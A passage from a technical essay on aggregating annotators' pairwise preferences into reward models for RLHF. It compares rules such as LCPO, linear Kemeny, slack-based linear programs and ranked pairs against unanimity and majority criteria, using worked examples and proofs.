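If disagreement causes the trouble, one remedy is to remove it before training. Ge and colleagues consider a loss that ignores the minority on each pair. It contains one term, ℓ(r(b) − r(a)), for every pair in which a majority prefers a to b. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers already do something similar, replacing the annotators' votes on a pair with the majority's choice and discarding the minority's votes as noise.

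This loss satisfies PMC if ℓ never decreases and takes some value below ℓ(0). Suppose that the PMC ranking is feasible. A parameter vector that produces it puts the majority's choice ahead on every pair, so scaling the vector up drives every term towards its lowest possible value. Any other ranking reverses at least one majority, and the term for that pair can never fall below ℓ(0), so the loss selects the PMC ranking. In the six-candidate example, the majority preferences match the two voters' ranking, with c′ above c.

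However, the PMC ranking may be infeasible even when every voter's own ranking is feasible. Ge and colleagues give an example with three features and seven candidates. P1, P2 and P3 each have the value 1 on one feature and 0 on the others. N1, N2 and N3 have −1 in the same places. The seventh, M, is a compromise with 1/4 on every feature. The three voters rank them as follows:

- P1, M, P2, P3, N3, N2, N1
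- P2, M, P1, P3, N3, N1, N2
- P3, M, P1, P2, N2, N1, N3

Each voter cares mostly about a different feature. For instance, parameters of 1, 0.2 and 0.1 produce the first ranking in the list. M is everyone's second choice and beats each of the others by at least two votes to one. The majority ranking is M, P1, P2, P3, N3, N2, N1.

No linear reward can rank M first. M's reward is a quarter of the sum of the three parameters, so it is at most three quarters of the largest absolute parameter value. One of the P or N candidates has a reward equal to that largest value, so it ranks above M. Geometrically, M lies inside the region enclosed by the other six candidates, and a linear reward always reaches its maximum at the edge. A linear reward can therefore be unable to rank a response that is moderately good in every respect first, even when a majority prefers it to every alternative.

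Nasipuri and colleagues state an exact test for when a linear reward can satisfy a set of preferences. For each preference, the test subtracts the features of the less preferred candidate from those of the preferred one. A linear reward can satisfy all the preferences unless some nonnegative weights, not all zero, make the weighted differences sum to zero. Here, a weight of 7 on each preference for M over a P and 1 on each preference for M over an N makes them sum to zero. The reward gaps, weighted the same way, then sum to zero for every θ, so they cannot all be positive.

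### Why knowing only who won each pair is not enough

An infeasible majority ranking creates a problem for every C1 rule, meaning a rule that depends only on which side won each pairwise vote. Ge and colleagues prove that all C1 rules violate PO when the output must come from a linear reward. The Copeland rule satisfies PO when every ranking is available, but restricting it to feasible rankings breaks PO because the restricted rule is still C1. One such restriction fills each position with the highest-scoring candidate that can feasibly go there.

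The proof extends the last example to four features, with candidates P1 to P4, N1 to N4, and M, which has a value of 1/5 on each feature. Each of the five voters ranks one P candidate first, M second, then the other three P candidates, and finally the N candidates in the reverse order of the P candidates. Every such ranking is feasible. For example, parameters of 1, 0.09, 0.06 and 0.03 give M a reward of about 0.24, which is below that of the voter's favourite and above that of every other candidate.

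Now consider four profiles, one in each row below. The table lists only the order of the P candidates, because that determines the rest.

| Candidate that nobody puts first | Two voters | Two voters | One voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | P2, P1, P3, P4 | P3, P1, P2, P4 | P4, P1, P2, P3 |
| P2 | P1, P2, P3, P4 | P3, P1, P2, P4 | P4, P1, P2, P3 |
| P3 | P1, P2, P3, P4 | P2, P1, P3, P4 | P4, P1, P2, P3 |
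| P4 | P1, P2, P3, P4 | P2, P1, P3, P4 | P3, P1, P2, P4 |

All four profiles have the same winner in every pairwise vote. In each profile, every candidate beats all those after it in the order M, P1, P2, P3, P4, N4, N3, N2, N1. M beats everyone because no P candidate has more than two first places. A C1 rule depends only on who wins each pairwise vote, so it must return the same ranking for all four profiles.

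As with three features, no linear reward can put M first, so any ranking the rule returns has some candidate above M. If that candidate is P1, the top row is a counterexample, because none of its five voters puts P1 first and all of them put M second, so all five prefer M to P1. The other rows are counterexamples for P2, P3 and P4 in the same way. If an N candidate is above M, any row is a counterexample, because every voter ranks all the N candidates below M.

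In the published version of this proof, the votes among the P candidates form a cycle, so those profiles have no PMC ranking, contrary to the paper's main text, which describes their PMC ranking as infeasible. The profiles in the table have no such cycle, and the same argument applies to them.

PO fails because the majority ranking can be infeasible. When that ranking is feasible, a C1 rule can return it without violating PO, since a PMC ranking always respects unanimity. Ge and colleagues add that a C1 rule must return it to satisfy PO, because the pairwise winners would be the same if every voter had submitted that ranking. When the ranking is infeasible, the rule has to overrule some majority, but its input doesn't show which majorities are unanimous. In the top row, M's margin is 1 over P1, 0.2 over P2 and P3, and 0.6 over P4. A rule that used the margins could put P2 or P3 above M and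 keep the unanimous preference for M over P1. A rule can also take the list of unanimous pairs as a separate input, as LCPO does.

### Kemeny restricted to feasible rankings

The Kemeny rule does use the size of each majority. Its linear version returns the feasible ranking that has the fewest disagreements with people's pairwise preferences. This is equivalent to minimizing a loss of 1 for each preference the ranking reverses and 0 for each it preserves. Because this loss is not convex, the theorem about convex losses doesn't show whether the rule satisfies PO. The rule does satisfy PMC, since a feasible PMC ranking always has the fewest disagreements.

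Ge and colleagues show that linear Kemeny nevertheless violates PO. Their example has seven features, six voters and twenty candidates in seven blocks. One block contains candidates 1 and 2, and each of the other six contains three candidates. The features in different blocks differ so much in scale that every voter ranks the blocks in the same order, with candidates 1 and 2 at the top.

Within each block, the order depends on a single inequality between two parameters. Candidate 1 beats candidate 2 if θ₁ > θ₂. Candidates 3, 4 and 5 lie on a line, with 4 in the middle, and they come in that order if θ₂ > θ₃. If θ₂ < θ₃, the order is 5, 4, 3. The remaining blocks continue the pattern, and the last one depends on θ₇ > θ₁. To put every block in its standard order, the parameters would have to satisfy

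θ₁ > θ₂ > θ₃ > θ₄ > θ₅ > θ₆ > θ₇ > θ₁,

which is impossible. Every feasible ranking reverses at least one block.

Each of the six voters reverses a different block of three. All six therefore rank candidate 1 above candidate 2, and in every block the standard order wins five votes to one. The majority ranking puts every block in its standard order, so the ordinary Kemeny rule would return it, but the linear version has to reverse a block.

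Reversing candidates 1 and 2 contradicts all six voters on one pair, which adds 6 disagreements. Reversing a block of three contradicts five voters and agrees with one on each of three pairs, which adds a net 3 × (5 − 1) = 12. The total is 24 disagreements if the rule reverses candidates 1 and 2, and 30 if it adopts any of the voters' own rankings. Linear Kemeny therefore puts candidate 2 first although all six voters put candidate 1 first, which violates both majority consistency and PO.

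This result was avoidable, because each voter's own ranking is feasible and keeps candidate 1 on top. It arises because Kemeny lets several smaller majorities outweigh a larger one, here three with a margin of 2/3 against one with a margin of 1. Kemeny always satisfies PO when every ranking is available, but it can violate PO here because a linear reward must reverse three pairs together or not at all.

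### More expressive reward models

Infeasible rankings and shared parameters both come from the limits of a linear reward, but a richer class of rewards does not necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that minimizing the loss can still violate both PO and PMC when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree d. With two features x and y, such a reward is a weighted sum of terms like x, y², or x³y, where the exponents in each term add up to at most d. The result holds for every loss that is strictly convex, bounded below and increasing at zero, which includes the BT loss but not the hinge loss.

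The counterexample again has three voters and two features, x and y. Two voters prefer whichever candidate has more x, and the third prefers whichever has more y. There are d(d + 1) + 2 candidates, labelled c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on.

1. Place c₀ and c₁ together at the origin, and arrange the others so that the voters disagree about every pair of them. Work out the rewards that would minimize the loss if each location could have any reward at all. These optimal rewards are unique, with c₀ and c₁ at zero and the rest rising in order.
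2. Choose the exact positions of the other candidates so that the function −x − y gives each of them its optimal reward. This leaves some freedom, which the construction uses to put them on d parallel lines, with d + 1 candidates on each line and none of the lines passing through the origin.
3. Show that no other polynomial of degree d fits equally well. The difference between two such polynomials would be zero at all the candidates. A polynomial of degree d that is zero at d + 1 points of a line is zero along the whole line, and so is divisible by the line's equation. After d lines, the only remaining factor is a constant. Since the difference is also zero at the origin, that constant is zero.
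4. Move c₀ a tiny distance to (δ, δ). It now has more x and more y than c₁, so all three voters prefer it. But −x − y falls in that direction. The new optimum is close to the old one, so it still gives c₀ a lower reward than c₁.

This also violates PMC, because two of the three voters share a ranking that the polynomial x reproduces. The best-fitting polynomial before the last step is linear even though higher-degree terms are available, because using them would not reduce the loss.

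For any fixed degree, the theorem gives a profile on which a polynomial reward model of that degree fails. Four candidates are enough for degree 1, while degree 10 takes 112. Conversely, for any given set of candidates, a polynomial of high enough degree can give each of them any reward, and BT training then satisfies PO on that set if annotators compare all pairs equally often. Extra capacity therefore helps with the responses in the training data, but it gives no guarantee when there are more responses than the model can fit separately. The argument also doesn't guarantee that the model will respect unanimous preferences about responses outside the training data.

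Hollender and Kraiczy prove a similar result for small neural networks. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units computes a surface made of flat pieces that meet along straight creases, with one crease per unit. They show that PO can fail for any number of units from two upwards when the parameters must stay within some finite bound. The number of candidates grows roughly as the cube of the number of units.

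The proof starts with a network whose creases are all parallel and whose flat pieces have different slopes. It places so many candidates on each sloping piece that any other optimal network must have three of them, not in a line, on one of its own flat pieces. Three such points determine a flat surface, so the two networks have the same slope there. The slopes are chosen so that this match forces all the other network's creases to be parallel too, and near the critical pair all optimal networks slope the same way. As with the polynomials, shifting one candidate of that pair slightly then makes every voter prefer it but lowers its reward. The theorem covers only PO, but two of the three voters share a ranking that such a network can produce, so the same example also violates PMC.

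Real reward models are much larger and usually transformers. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the failures extend to networks of any fixed depth and width on top of frozen features, and to transformers of any fixed architecture, again with suitable bounds on the parameters. Nobody has proved this. The proofs for polynomials and small networks depend on knowing every optimal reward near one pair of candidates, which is much harder to establish for a deep network. They also concern exact minimizers and specially constructed profiles, so they don't estimate how often a trained model reverses a unanimous preference.

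In all of these results, the features stay fixed while training changes the reward. To study how richer features affect the loss, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, divide its avoidable part into two components. One comes from features that fail to distinguish responses about which annotators have different preferences. The other comes from pooled preferences that no single reward could fit, such as a Condorcet cycle. Richer features reduce the first component but can increase the second by revealing more cycles.

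Suppose three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next with two thirds of the votes. If the reward model uses one binary feature, two of the responses have the same feature value and must get the same reward, even though annotators prefer one to the other by two to one. A second binary feature can distinguish all three, but the rewards still can't match the votes, because each of the three reward gaps around the cycle would have to be ln 2, and the gaps around any cycle must add up to zero. In both cases the best available reward scores all three responses equally, so the second feature doesn't improve the fit. In experiments on preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total loss at an intermediate number of feature dimensions.

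## First view: unanimity first, then majority rule

When a reward model can't match every majority, developers have to decide which preferences it may reverse. On one view, it should never reverse a unanimous preference, and it should follow majorities as far as that constraint allows. Ge and colleagues designed a rule that does this, called leximax Copeland subject to PO (LCPO). LCPO relies on an assumption about the voters, which Nasipuri and colleagues try to remove.

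### Why unanimity might come first

Halpern and colleagues concede that perfect agreement is rare in practice. They defend PO by arguing that unanimity is the strongest signal of consensus feedback can contain, so a method that reverses a unanimous preference does worse than every standard voting rule. Reversing a majority preference at least gives the minority the order it wanted, but reversing a unanimous preference benefits none of the annotators.

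Unanimous preferences also never conflict with each other. Each voter's ranking contains all of them, so if one voter's ranking is feasible, some reward respects them all. No lower level of agreement rules out conflict in general. Suppose 100 voters rank 100 candidates in the same circular order, each starting from a different candidate. Then for each candidate, 99 of the 100 voters prefer it to the next one around the circle, and no ranking can respect all of these preferences.

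Unanimity is rare, which limits how much the constraint achieves. Hollender and Kraiczy think PO matters most when the voters are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. If one response is better than another on all three, giving the better response a lower reward is hard to defend. With human annotators, developers usually see only a sample of opinions, and a unanimous sample can come from a divided population. If 5% of people disagree with a preference, ten randomly chosen annotators will all share it about 60% of the time.

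### How LCPO fills a ranking

LCPO starts from the Copeland scores, which count each candidate's pairwise wins. It then fills the ranking from the top:

1. List every pair on which all voters agree.
2. For the next open position, take the unplaced candidates in order of Copeland score, highest first.
3. For each one, check whether some linear reward puts it in that position, keeps the positions already filled, and respects every unanimous preference.
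4. Give the position to the first candidate that passes, and go on to the next position.

Each check is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. It looks for a parameter vector θ such that r(a) ≥ r(b) + 1 for every required preference of a over b. Requiring a gap of 1 rules out only ties, because any θ that produces the right order can be scaled up until every gap is at least 1. With m candidates, LCPO needs at most m(m + 1)/2 of these programs.

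The nine-candidate example behind the theorem on C1 rules illustrates the rule. The compromise candidate M beats every other candidate but can't come first under any linear reward. The majority order is M, P1, P2, P3, P4, N4, N3, N2, N1. In the profile where nobody ranks P1 first, all five voters prefer M to P1.

| Position | Checks | Placed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | M fails because no linear reward puts it first. P1 fails because M must stay above it. P2 passes. | P2 |
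| 2 | M passes. | M |
| 3 to 7 | Each candidate passes at the first attempt. | P1, P3, P4, N4, N3 |
| 8 | N2 fails because any linear reward with P2 above P1 has N1 above N2. N1 passes. | N1 |
| 9 | Only one candidate is left. | N2 |

The result is the ranking that two of the five voters submitted. It reverses three majority preferences, each held by three voters to two (M over P2, P1 over P2, and N2 over N1). Without the unanimity constraint, the same procedure would have put P1 first and reversed only one majority preference, which all five voters share.

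In the other three profiles of that example, some voters put P1 first, so LCPO puts P1 first and M second. A C1 rule can't change its ranking in this way, because the pairwise winners are the same in all four profiles. The theorem doesn't apply to LCPO because LCPO also uses the list of unanimous pairs.

### Why it satisfies four criteria

Ge and colleagues prove that LCPO satisfies PO, PMC, majority consistency and winner monotonicity. Winner monotonicity means that a candidate in first place stays there if a voter moves it up. The proofs assume that every voter's ranking is feasible and that a fixed order breaks ties in the Copeland score.

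- PO: every linear program includes all the unanimous preferences, so the final ranking respects them. The procedure can't get stuck, because any voter's own ranking is feasible and respects unanimity, and each later step keeps at least one such ranking available.
- PMC: suppose the PMC ranking is feasible. Its top candidate beats all m − 1 others, the next beats m − 2, and so on, so the Copeland scores follow the same order. At each position, LCPO therefore first checks the candidate that the PMC ranking puts there. The check succeeds because the PMC ranking is feasible and respects unanimity.
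- Majority consistency: if more than half of the voters put a first, a beats every other candidate, so LCPO checks it first. The check succeeds because any of those voters' rankings is feasible, respects unanimity and has a on top.
- Winner monotonicity: suppose LCPO puts a first, and a voter then moves a up. The candidates that LCPO checked before a had all failed. No new candidate can join them ahead of a, since a's Copeland score can only rise and the others' can only fall. No unanimous preference disappears either. The only ones that could are preferences for some candidate over a, and there were none, because a came first. With at least the same constraints in place, the candidates that failed before fail again. Any new unanimous preference has the form "a over b", which every ranking with a on top respects, so a passes.

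### What LCPO ignores

LCPO treats a preference shared by all but one voter the same as one shared by a bare majority. Suppose each group of voters in the worked example were 100 times as large, and one more voter ranked the candidates P1, M, P2, P3, P4, N4, N3, N2, N1. The pairwise winners would stay the same, but 500 of 501 voters would now prefer M to P1, so the constraint would no longer apply. P1 would pass the first check, and LCPO would return the new voter's ranking.

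That ranking reverses only one majority preference, but 500 of the 501 voters share that preference. The earlier result was still available and would have reversed three majorities of 301 to 200. If the new voter made a mistake, one annotator's error has removed all the protection the other 500 had. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes LCPO as using margins to break ties between equal Copeland scores. The original rule breaks such ties arbitrarily, and margins would not help here because M and P1 have different scores.

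LCPO also violates separability, which requires that if two groups of voters produce the same ranking, the combined group must produce it too. This would matter to a developer who merges datasets. Ge and colleagues give an example with seven candidates, where every ranking is feasible and LCPO is therefore the same as Copeland. In a group of five voters, a wins five pairwise votes and b wins four. In a group of three, a wins six and b wins five. The other candidates have the same order in both groups, so the two rankings are identical. But in the combined group, b wins six and a wins five, so b comes first.

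The combined result is easy to defend because b beats every other candidate, which makes it the Condorcet winner. The result for the group of five is more questionable. Four of those five voters prefer b to a, but Copeland ranks a first because a wins more pairwise comparisons. When the groups merge, that four-to-one preference outweighs the two-to-one preference for a in the other group. Copeland scores aren't enough to predict this because they don't include the size of each win.

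Linear Kemeny satisfies separability, because the disagreements in two groups add up, but it violates PO. Ge and colleagues show that adding a unanimity constraint doesn't make it satisfy both. Their example builds on the one with twenty candidates and six voters. All six put candidate 1 first and candidate 2 second, and each reverses a different block of three other candidates. With the constraint, linear Kemeny has to return one of the six voters' rankings, say the first voter's.

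Suppose a second group has three voters, two of whom submit that same ranking, while the third puts candidate 2 first and reverses no other block. The rule returns the first voter's ranking for this group as well. In the combined group, one voter of nine prefers candidate 2 to candidate 1, so the constraint no longer applies. Reversing candidates 1 and 2 now adds a net 7 disagreements (8 − 1), while reversing the first voter's block of three adds 9, or 3 × (6 − 3). The rule therefore puts candidate 2 first, although eight of the nine voters put candidate 1 first. This also violates majority consistency, which LCPO satisfies.

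Ge and colleagues also consider a rule that fills positions from the top in order of first-place votes. They find that it satisfies separability, majority consistency and winner monotonicity. But it violates pairwise majority consistency (PMC), because a candidate can beat every other candidate in pairwise votes while getting very few first-place votes.

### If the voters' own rankings are not feasible

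The proofs don't require the strong assumption that every voter's ranking is feasible, meaning that a linear reward can produce it. LCPO returns a result as long as one voter's ranking is feasible. The proof of majority consistency requires a feasible ranking from at least one voter who put the majority's favourite first.

If no voter has one, LCPO may return nothing. For example, when the three candidates have feature values 0, 1 and 2, a linear reward always puts the middle one second. If everyone ranks that candidate first, every candidate fails the check for the first position. This is a poor property for a rule meant to protect consensus, because the rule can return nothing when the reward model can't represent the consensus.

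LCPO needs only the majority's choice on each pair and the list of unanimous pairs, not complete rankings. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating these from a sample of comparisons, or fitting a parameter vector to each annotator's answers and using the ranking it implies. Fitted rankings are always feasible, so with them the rule always returns a result. But it then protects unanimity among the fitted rankings, which may differ from what the annotators prefer.

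### Adding a correction to each candidate's reward

Nasipuri and colleagues drop the assumption and relax the reward model instead. They give every candidate c a correction ε_c of its own (they call it slack), so that its reward is

r(c) = ⟨θ, x_c⟩ + ε_c,

where ⟨θ, x_c⟩ is the ordinary linear reward. With corrections, every ranking is possible. The question is how small they can be if the corrected reward has to meet the criteria. The main program, LP2, chooses θ and the corrections to

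minimize Σ |ε_c|

subject to

- ⟨θ, x_a − x_b⟩ + ε_a − ε_b ≥ η for every preference of a over b in a set P,
- −1 ≤ θ_j ≤ 1 for every entry of θ.

The designer picks η, the minimum reward gap for each of these preferences. The limits on θ fix the scale of the linear part. Without them, multiplying θ by a large number could make small differences in features produce a reward gap large enough to meet any minimum.

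If the majority preferences contain no cycle, P contains all of them. Otherwise, the method sorts the candidates by how many others beat them, fewest first, and deletes each majority preference for a later candidate over an earlier one. If no pair is tied, this deletes at most five times as many preferences as necessary to remove the cycles.

If everyone prefers a to b, then b has more defeats than a and comes after it, so the deletion never removes a unanimous preference. Copeland satisfies PO for the same reason. A Condorcet winner has no defeats and comes first, so it keeps all its wins. The corrected reward therefore satisfies PO, PMC, Condorcet consistency and majority consistency for any voter rankings and features. An earlier version, LP1, dropped all majority preferences except the unanimous ones whenever there was a cycle, and it could fail Condorcet consistency.

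LP2 also requires only one linear program, with d + 2m variables, where d is the number of features, while LCPO may need on the order of m² programs. But like LCPO, LP2 does not use the size of majorities. In the 100-voter cycle of A, B and C, every candidate has one defeat, so the order depends on the tie-break. The order B, C, A would go against the largest majority, A's 65-to-35 win over B.

### What the total correction measures

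Nasipuri and colleagues interpret the smallest total correction as the distance between what the criteria require and what the features can express. They prove that in LP2 this total is at most η⌊m²/4⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. The bound holds because one can set θ to zero, put the candidates in any order that agrees with P, and space their corrections η apart, centred on zero. This meets every constraint, and the sizes of the corrections add up to η⌊m²/4⌋. The smallest total can be at least half of this bound when everyone agrees on one ranking but the features are so close together that the linear part can't create a gap larger than η/2.

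The bound shrinks with η, so a small total on its own is weak evidence that a linear reward nearly fits. With ten candidates and η = 0.00001, the total can't exceed 0.00025, even if the features are useless. Comparing the total with the bound is more informative.

A positive total doesn't prove that a linear reward is inadequate either. Suppose two candidates have feature values 0 and 0.1, everyone prefers the one at 0.1, and η = 1. Any positive θ ranks them correctly, but the limits on θ keep the gap at 0.1 or less, so the program's total correction is 0.9. When a linear reward can satisfy all the preferences in P, the total is zero exactly when some θ within the limits scores the preferred candidate at least η higher for every preference in P.

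The test with weighted feature differences, which showed that a linear reward can't put the compromise candidate M first, doesn't depend on η. It uses Paul Gordan's theorem that either a linear reward can satisfy all the preferences in P, or there are weights μ_ab ≥ 0, not all zero, for which Σ μ_ab (x_a − x_b) = 0, but not both. So when no linear reward can satisfy the preferences, such weights prove it, and anyone can check the proof by computing the sum.

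Nasipuri and colleagues treat μ_ab as a flow from a to b. The weighted sum then equals the sum of each candidate's features multiplied by its net outflow. Since P has no cycles, some net outflows are not zero. If the features are not specially aligned, at least d + 2 candidates must have a nonzero net outflow, so any conflict between P and a linear reward involves at least that many candidates.

### New responses have no corrections

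The corrections are specific to particular candidates, so a response that nobody has ranked doesn't have one. Developers can score such responses only with the linear part, and the guarantees for the corrected reward don't apply to it.

Nasipuri and colleagues show this with an example. Four candidates are each described by one feature, with values −3 for c₁, −2 for c₂, −1 for c₃ and 60 for c₄. The only voter ranks them c₃, c₂, c₄, c₁, so all six pairwise preferences are unanimous. No linear reward can satisfy them all, because preferring c₃ over c₂ requires a positive θ and preferring c₂ over c₄ requires a negative one. In Gordan's test, weighting the first preference's feature difference by 62 and the second's by 1 gives 62 × 1 + 1 × (−62) = 0, so LCPO returns nothing.

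With η = 1, the smallest total correction for θ between −1/62 and 0 is 4 + 60θ. LP2 chooses θ = −1/62, with a total of about 3.03. Going further below zero would increase the total again, and any positive θ needs more than 4. The corrections are about +1.02 for c₃ and −2.02 for c₁, and with them all six preferences hold. Without them, only the sign of θ matters:

| Sign of θ | Ranking by the linear part | Preferences reversed |
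|---|---|---|
| Negative (LP2's choice) | c₁, c₂, c₃, c₄ | 4 of 6 |
| Positive | c₄, c₃, c₂, c₁ | 2 of 6 |

LP2 selects the worse direction because c₄ lies so far from the others. A positive θ gives c₄ a much higher reward than c₂ and c₃, which takes large corrections to undo. A small negative θ puts four pairs in the wrong order, but only by small amounts, so the corrections are small too.

Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a cost for the linear part's own mistakes. For each preference in P, the shortfall u_ab is how far the linear reward gap falls below η, or zero if it doesn't. The new program, LP3, keeps LP2's constraints and minimizes

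Σ |ε_c| + λ · Σ u_ab.

With λ = 0 this is LP2. Raising λ never increases the total shortfall or reduces the total correction. The total correction is at most the smaller of η⌊m²/4⌋ + λη|P| and (η + Δ√d)⌊m²/4⌋, where |P| is the number of preferences in P and Δ is the largest distance between the features of two candidates that P compares. The second bound, which doesn't depend on λ, holds because the linear part can put a pair in the wrong order by at most Δ√d, so spacing the corrections η + Δ√d apart is always enough.

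LP3 reduces the total shortfall, which is not the same as the number of reversed preferences. In the four-candidate example, the paper reports that LP3 with λ = 30 switches to θ = 0.0158, which reverses only two preferences. The program as defined doesn't give this result. For θ between −1/62 and 1/63, the shortfalls on the six pairs add up to 6 + 56θ, so a negative θ also lowers the total, and LP3 keeps θ = −1/62 for every λ. The reported value fits a version that includes only the three pairs of adjacent candidates in the voter's ranking. Even then, λ = 30 gives a tie between −1/62 and 1/63.

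The version that LP3 approximates solves the example. It counts each preference with a positive shortfall as 1, regardless of the shortfall's size. For λ above about 30.5, its solution is θ = 1, with two preferences reversed and a total correction of 64. In general, any λ above (η + Δ√d)⌊m²/4⌋ minimizes the number of preferences whose linear gap falls short of η. But this version is an integer program, which can take far too long to solve with many candidates, so the researchers replaced it with LP3.

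Another, more basic problem for anyone who puts unanimity first is that LP2 and LP3 use only the winner of each pairwise vote. They treat unanimous preferences like any other majority preference in P, and the deletion step only counts defeats. If the solver breaks ties consistently, the linear part is a C1 rule, and every such rule violates PO on some profile, even when all voters' rankings are feasible. In the nine-candidate example, both programs would return the same θ for all four profiles. If that θ is zero, all the rewards are equal. Otherwise it puts some candidate above M, even though every voter in at least one of the profiles prefers M to that candidate. LCPO respects unanimity in all four. In experiments, LP3's linear part reversed fewer preferences overall than BT training, but in several tests it reversed more of the unanimous ones.

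A developer could instead require the linear part to respect every unanimous preference and use the corrections only for the other majority preferences. This would restore PO for the deployed reward whenever a linear reward can satisfy it. Otherwise, the program would have no solution, which is the weakness of LCPO that the corrections were meant to remove.

Even LCPO guarantees PO only for the candidates that voters ranked. Hollender and Kraiczy propose a stricter version for linear rewards. If every voter would prefer a particular difference in features, the learned reward must favour it too, whether or not it appears in the data. LCPO can fail this test. Suppose the only candidates are at (1, 0) and (0, 0), and every voter's parameters are positive, so everyone prefers the one at (1, 0). The vector θ = (1, −3) satisfies LCPO's linear program because it scores that candidate 1 higher than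 the other. But if two new responses differ by (1, 1), every voter prefers the one with the higher values, while this reward scores it 2 lower. Any average of the voters' parameter vectors would pass the test, but developers don't observe those vectors, and many different ones fit the same rankings.

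## Second view: larger majorities should prevail over smaller ones

LCPO stops protecting a preference as soon as one voter dissents, as the profile with 501 voters showed. Under margin priority, a preference that 500 of 501 voters share still ranks just after the unanimous ones, and a rule may reverse it only if it conflicts with preferences that are at least as widely shared.

A version of ranked pairs achieves this for linear rewards and also satisfies PO and PMC. However, it does not satisfy majority consistency, because margin priority sometimes requires a rule to overrule a majority that agrees on the best response.

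### The case for ranking majorities by size

Nehring and Pivato (2013), in *Majority rule in the absence of a majority*, ask what majority rule means when the majorities on separate questions contradict each other. They answer that "smaller supermajorities must yield to larger supermajorities". They allow any set of linked yes/no questions and any restriction on the combinations of answers, so their results also cover the rankings that a linear reward can produce.

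Supporters of this view start from the idea that everyone's judgment counts equally and that the result should depend as little as possible on any one person's. Suppose that five voters agree on the order of eight candidates but place a ninth candidate 1st, 2nd, 2nd, 3rd and 9th. Pairwise majorities put that candidate at the median position, 2nd. The Borda rule puts it roughly at the mean, 3.4. If the voter who ranked it 9th had ranked it 3rd instead, the median would have stayed the same, but the mean would have been 2.2. BT training with an unrestricted reward ranks candidates as Borda does, so one extreme ranking can influence it in the same way.

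Nehring and Pivato compare two feasible rankings by counting the majority preferences that each one agrees with. One ranking dominates another if, at every level of support above one half, it agrees with at least as many of the preferences that have at least that much support, and at some level it agrees with more. They call a ranking supermajority efficient if no feasible ranking dominates it. In a cycle of three candidates with different margins, the only supermajority efficient ranking is the one that overrules only the narrowest majority. With four or more candidates, several rankings can be supermajority efficient, and choosing among them requires weighing majorities of different sizes against each other.

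The argument assumes all pairs matter equally. Nehring and Pivato say it becomes questionable if people care much more about one comparison than the rest. They also find majority rule more plausible for settling disagreements about what is best for a group than for weighing the welfare of individuals. Annotators sometimes judge which answer is more accurate and sometimes say which one they like, so their feedback can be of either kind.

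### Adding margins up or taking them in order

The Kemeny rule weighs majorities by adding their margins. This follows from an identity that Madarasi (2026) states in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*. A ranking's total disagreements with the voters equal the number of minority votes on all pairs, which is the same for every ranking, plus the margins (in votes) of the majorities it reverses. In the 100-voter cycle of A, B and C, the minorities have 35, 40 and 45 votes, which add up to 120. The ranking A, B, C reverses one majority, with a margin of 10 votes, which gives the 130 disagreements found earlier.

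Ranked pairs takes the margins in order, from largest to smallest, and never adds them. Tideman designed it this way so that a candidate could not win by nominating someone to split an opponent's vote. In *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (1987), he recalls doing this himself at age 12, when he ran for class treasurer against a girl named Michelle. He also nominated her best friend, the two split their supporters, and he won with 13 votes to 12 and 11.

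Adding margins is open to a similar trick. In one of Tideman's examples, 48 voters choose among V, X and Y, and the majorities form a cycle. Two more candidates, W and Z, then join, and every voter ranks W next to V and Z next to Y.

| Majority | Margin in votes | Pairs of this kind after W and Z join | Sum of their margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| V over X | 18 | 2 | 36 |
| X over Y | 16 | 2 | 32 |
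| Y over V | 14 | 4 | 56 |

With three candidates, Kemeny reverses the margin of 14 and puts V first. With five, the four margins of 14 add up to 56, so it reverses the two margins of 16 instead, which add up to 32, and puts Y first. Ranked pairs puts V first both times, because a margin of 14 is smaller than one of 16 no matter how many copies of it there are. Tideman concedes that a strict order of priority might seem inappropriate, but he thinks a rule based only on margins needs one to be independent of clones. In RLHF, the winner under Kemeny could therefore depend on how many paraphrases of an answer the developers happened to sample.

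Nehring and Pivato describe both methods with one formula, which also covers Aazami and Bray's p-orderings. Each rule uses an increasing function φ to score rankings. A ranking gains φ(margin) for every majority it respects and loses φ(margin) for every majority it reverses, and the rule chooses the feasible ranking with the highest total. With φ(t) = t^p, the rule is Kemeny at p = 1. As p grows, it approaches a limit that Nehring and Pivato call Leximax, which agrees with ranked pairs whenever all margins differ.

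The profile on which linear Kemeny violates PO shows how heavily larger margins must be weighted to preserve a unanimous preference. The rule must reverse either one unanimous preference, with a margin of 1, or a block of three preferences with margins of 2/3. With margins raised to the power p, the penalties are 1 and 3 · (2/3)^p. The penalty for reversing the block is 2 for p = 1 and 1.33 for p = 2, so the rule reverses the unanimous preference in both cases. For p = 3 the block's penalty is 0.89, so the rule reverses the block and keeps the unanimous preference. The outcome changes at p ≈ 2.7.

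But no fixed p guarantees PO for every profile; only the strict order of priority does. The three candidates in a block lie on a line, so a linear reward reverses all their pairs together. A line of k candidates has k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and with four candidates the penalty at p = 3 is already 1.78. For any p, the penalty for reversing a long enough line exceeds the penalty for reversing a unanimous preference.

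A drawback of that order is that ranked pairs would reverse a hundred preferences that 60% of voters share to keep one that 61% share. This matters less if the hundred are all comparisons along one line of features, because they then repeat one question and their number reflects the developers' sampling. If they are separate questions, a rule that adds margins seems more reasonable, though it would need a separate constraint to protect unanimity.

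### Ranked pairs for linear rewards

Ordinary ranked pairs checks only for cycles, which is not enough to ensure that a linear reward can represent the result. Judgment aggregation, the study of how groups can answer linked yes/no questions consistently, already has a suitable generalization, which *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules, and their properties* (2015) calls the ranked agenda rule. This rule goes through the questions from the largest majority to the smallest and adopts the majority's answer unless it contradicts the answers already adopted.

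*An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) gives an example with 17 judges. Thirteen accept a claim q, eleven deny that p and q are both true, and ten accept that p and r are both true. The rule adopts the first two judgments, which together imply that p is false, so the rule rejects the third even though a majority supports it.

For linear rewards, a set of preferences is consistent if a single parameter vector θ satisfies all of them. The rule, which can be called linear ranked pairs, works as follows.

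1. Sort the majority preferences from the largest margin to the smallest.
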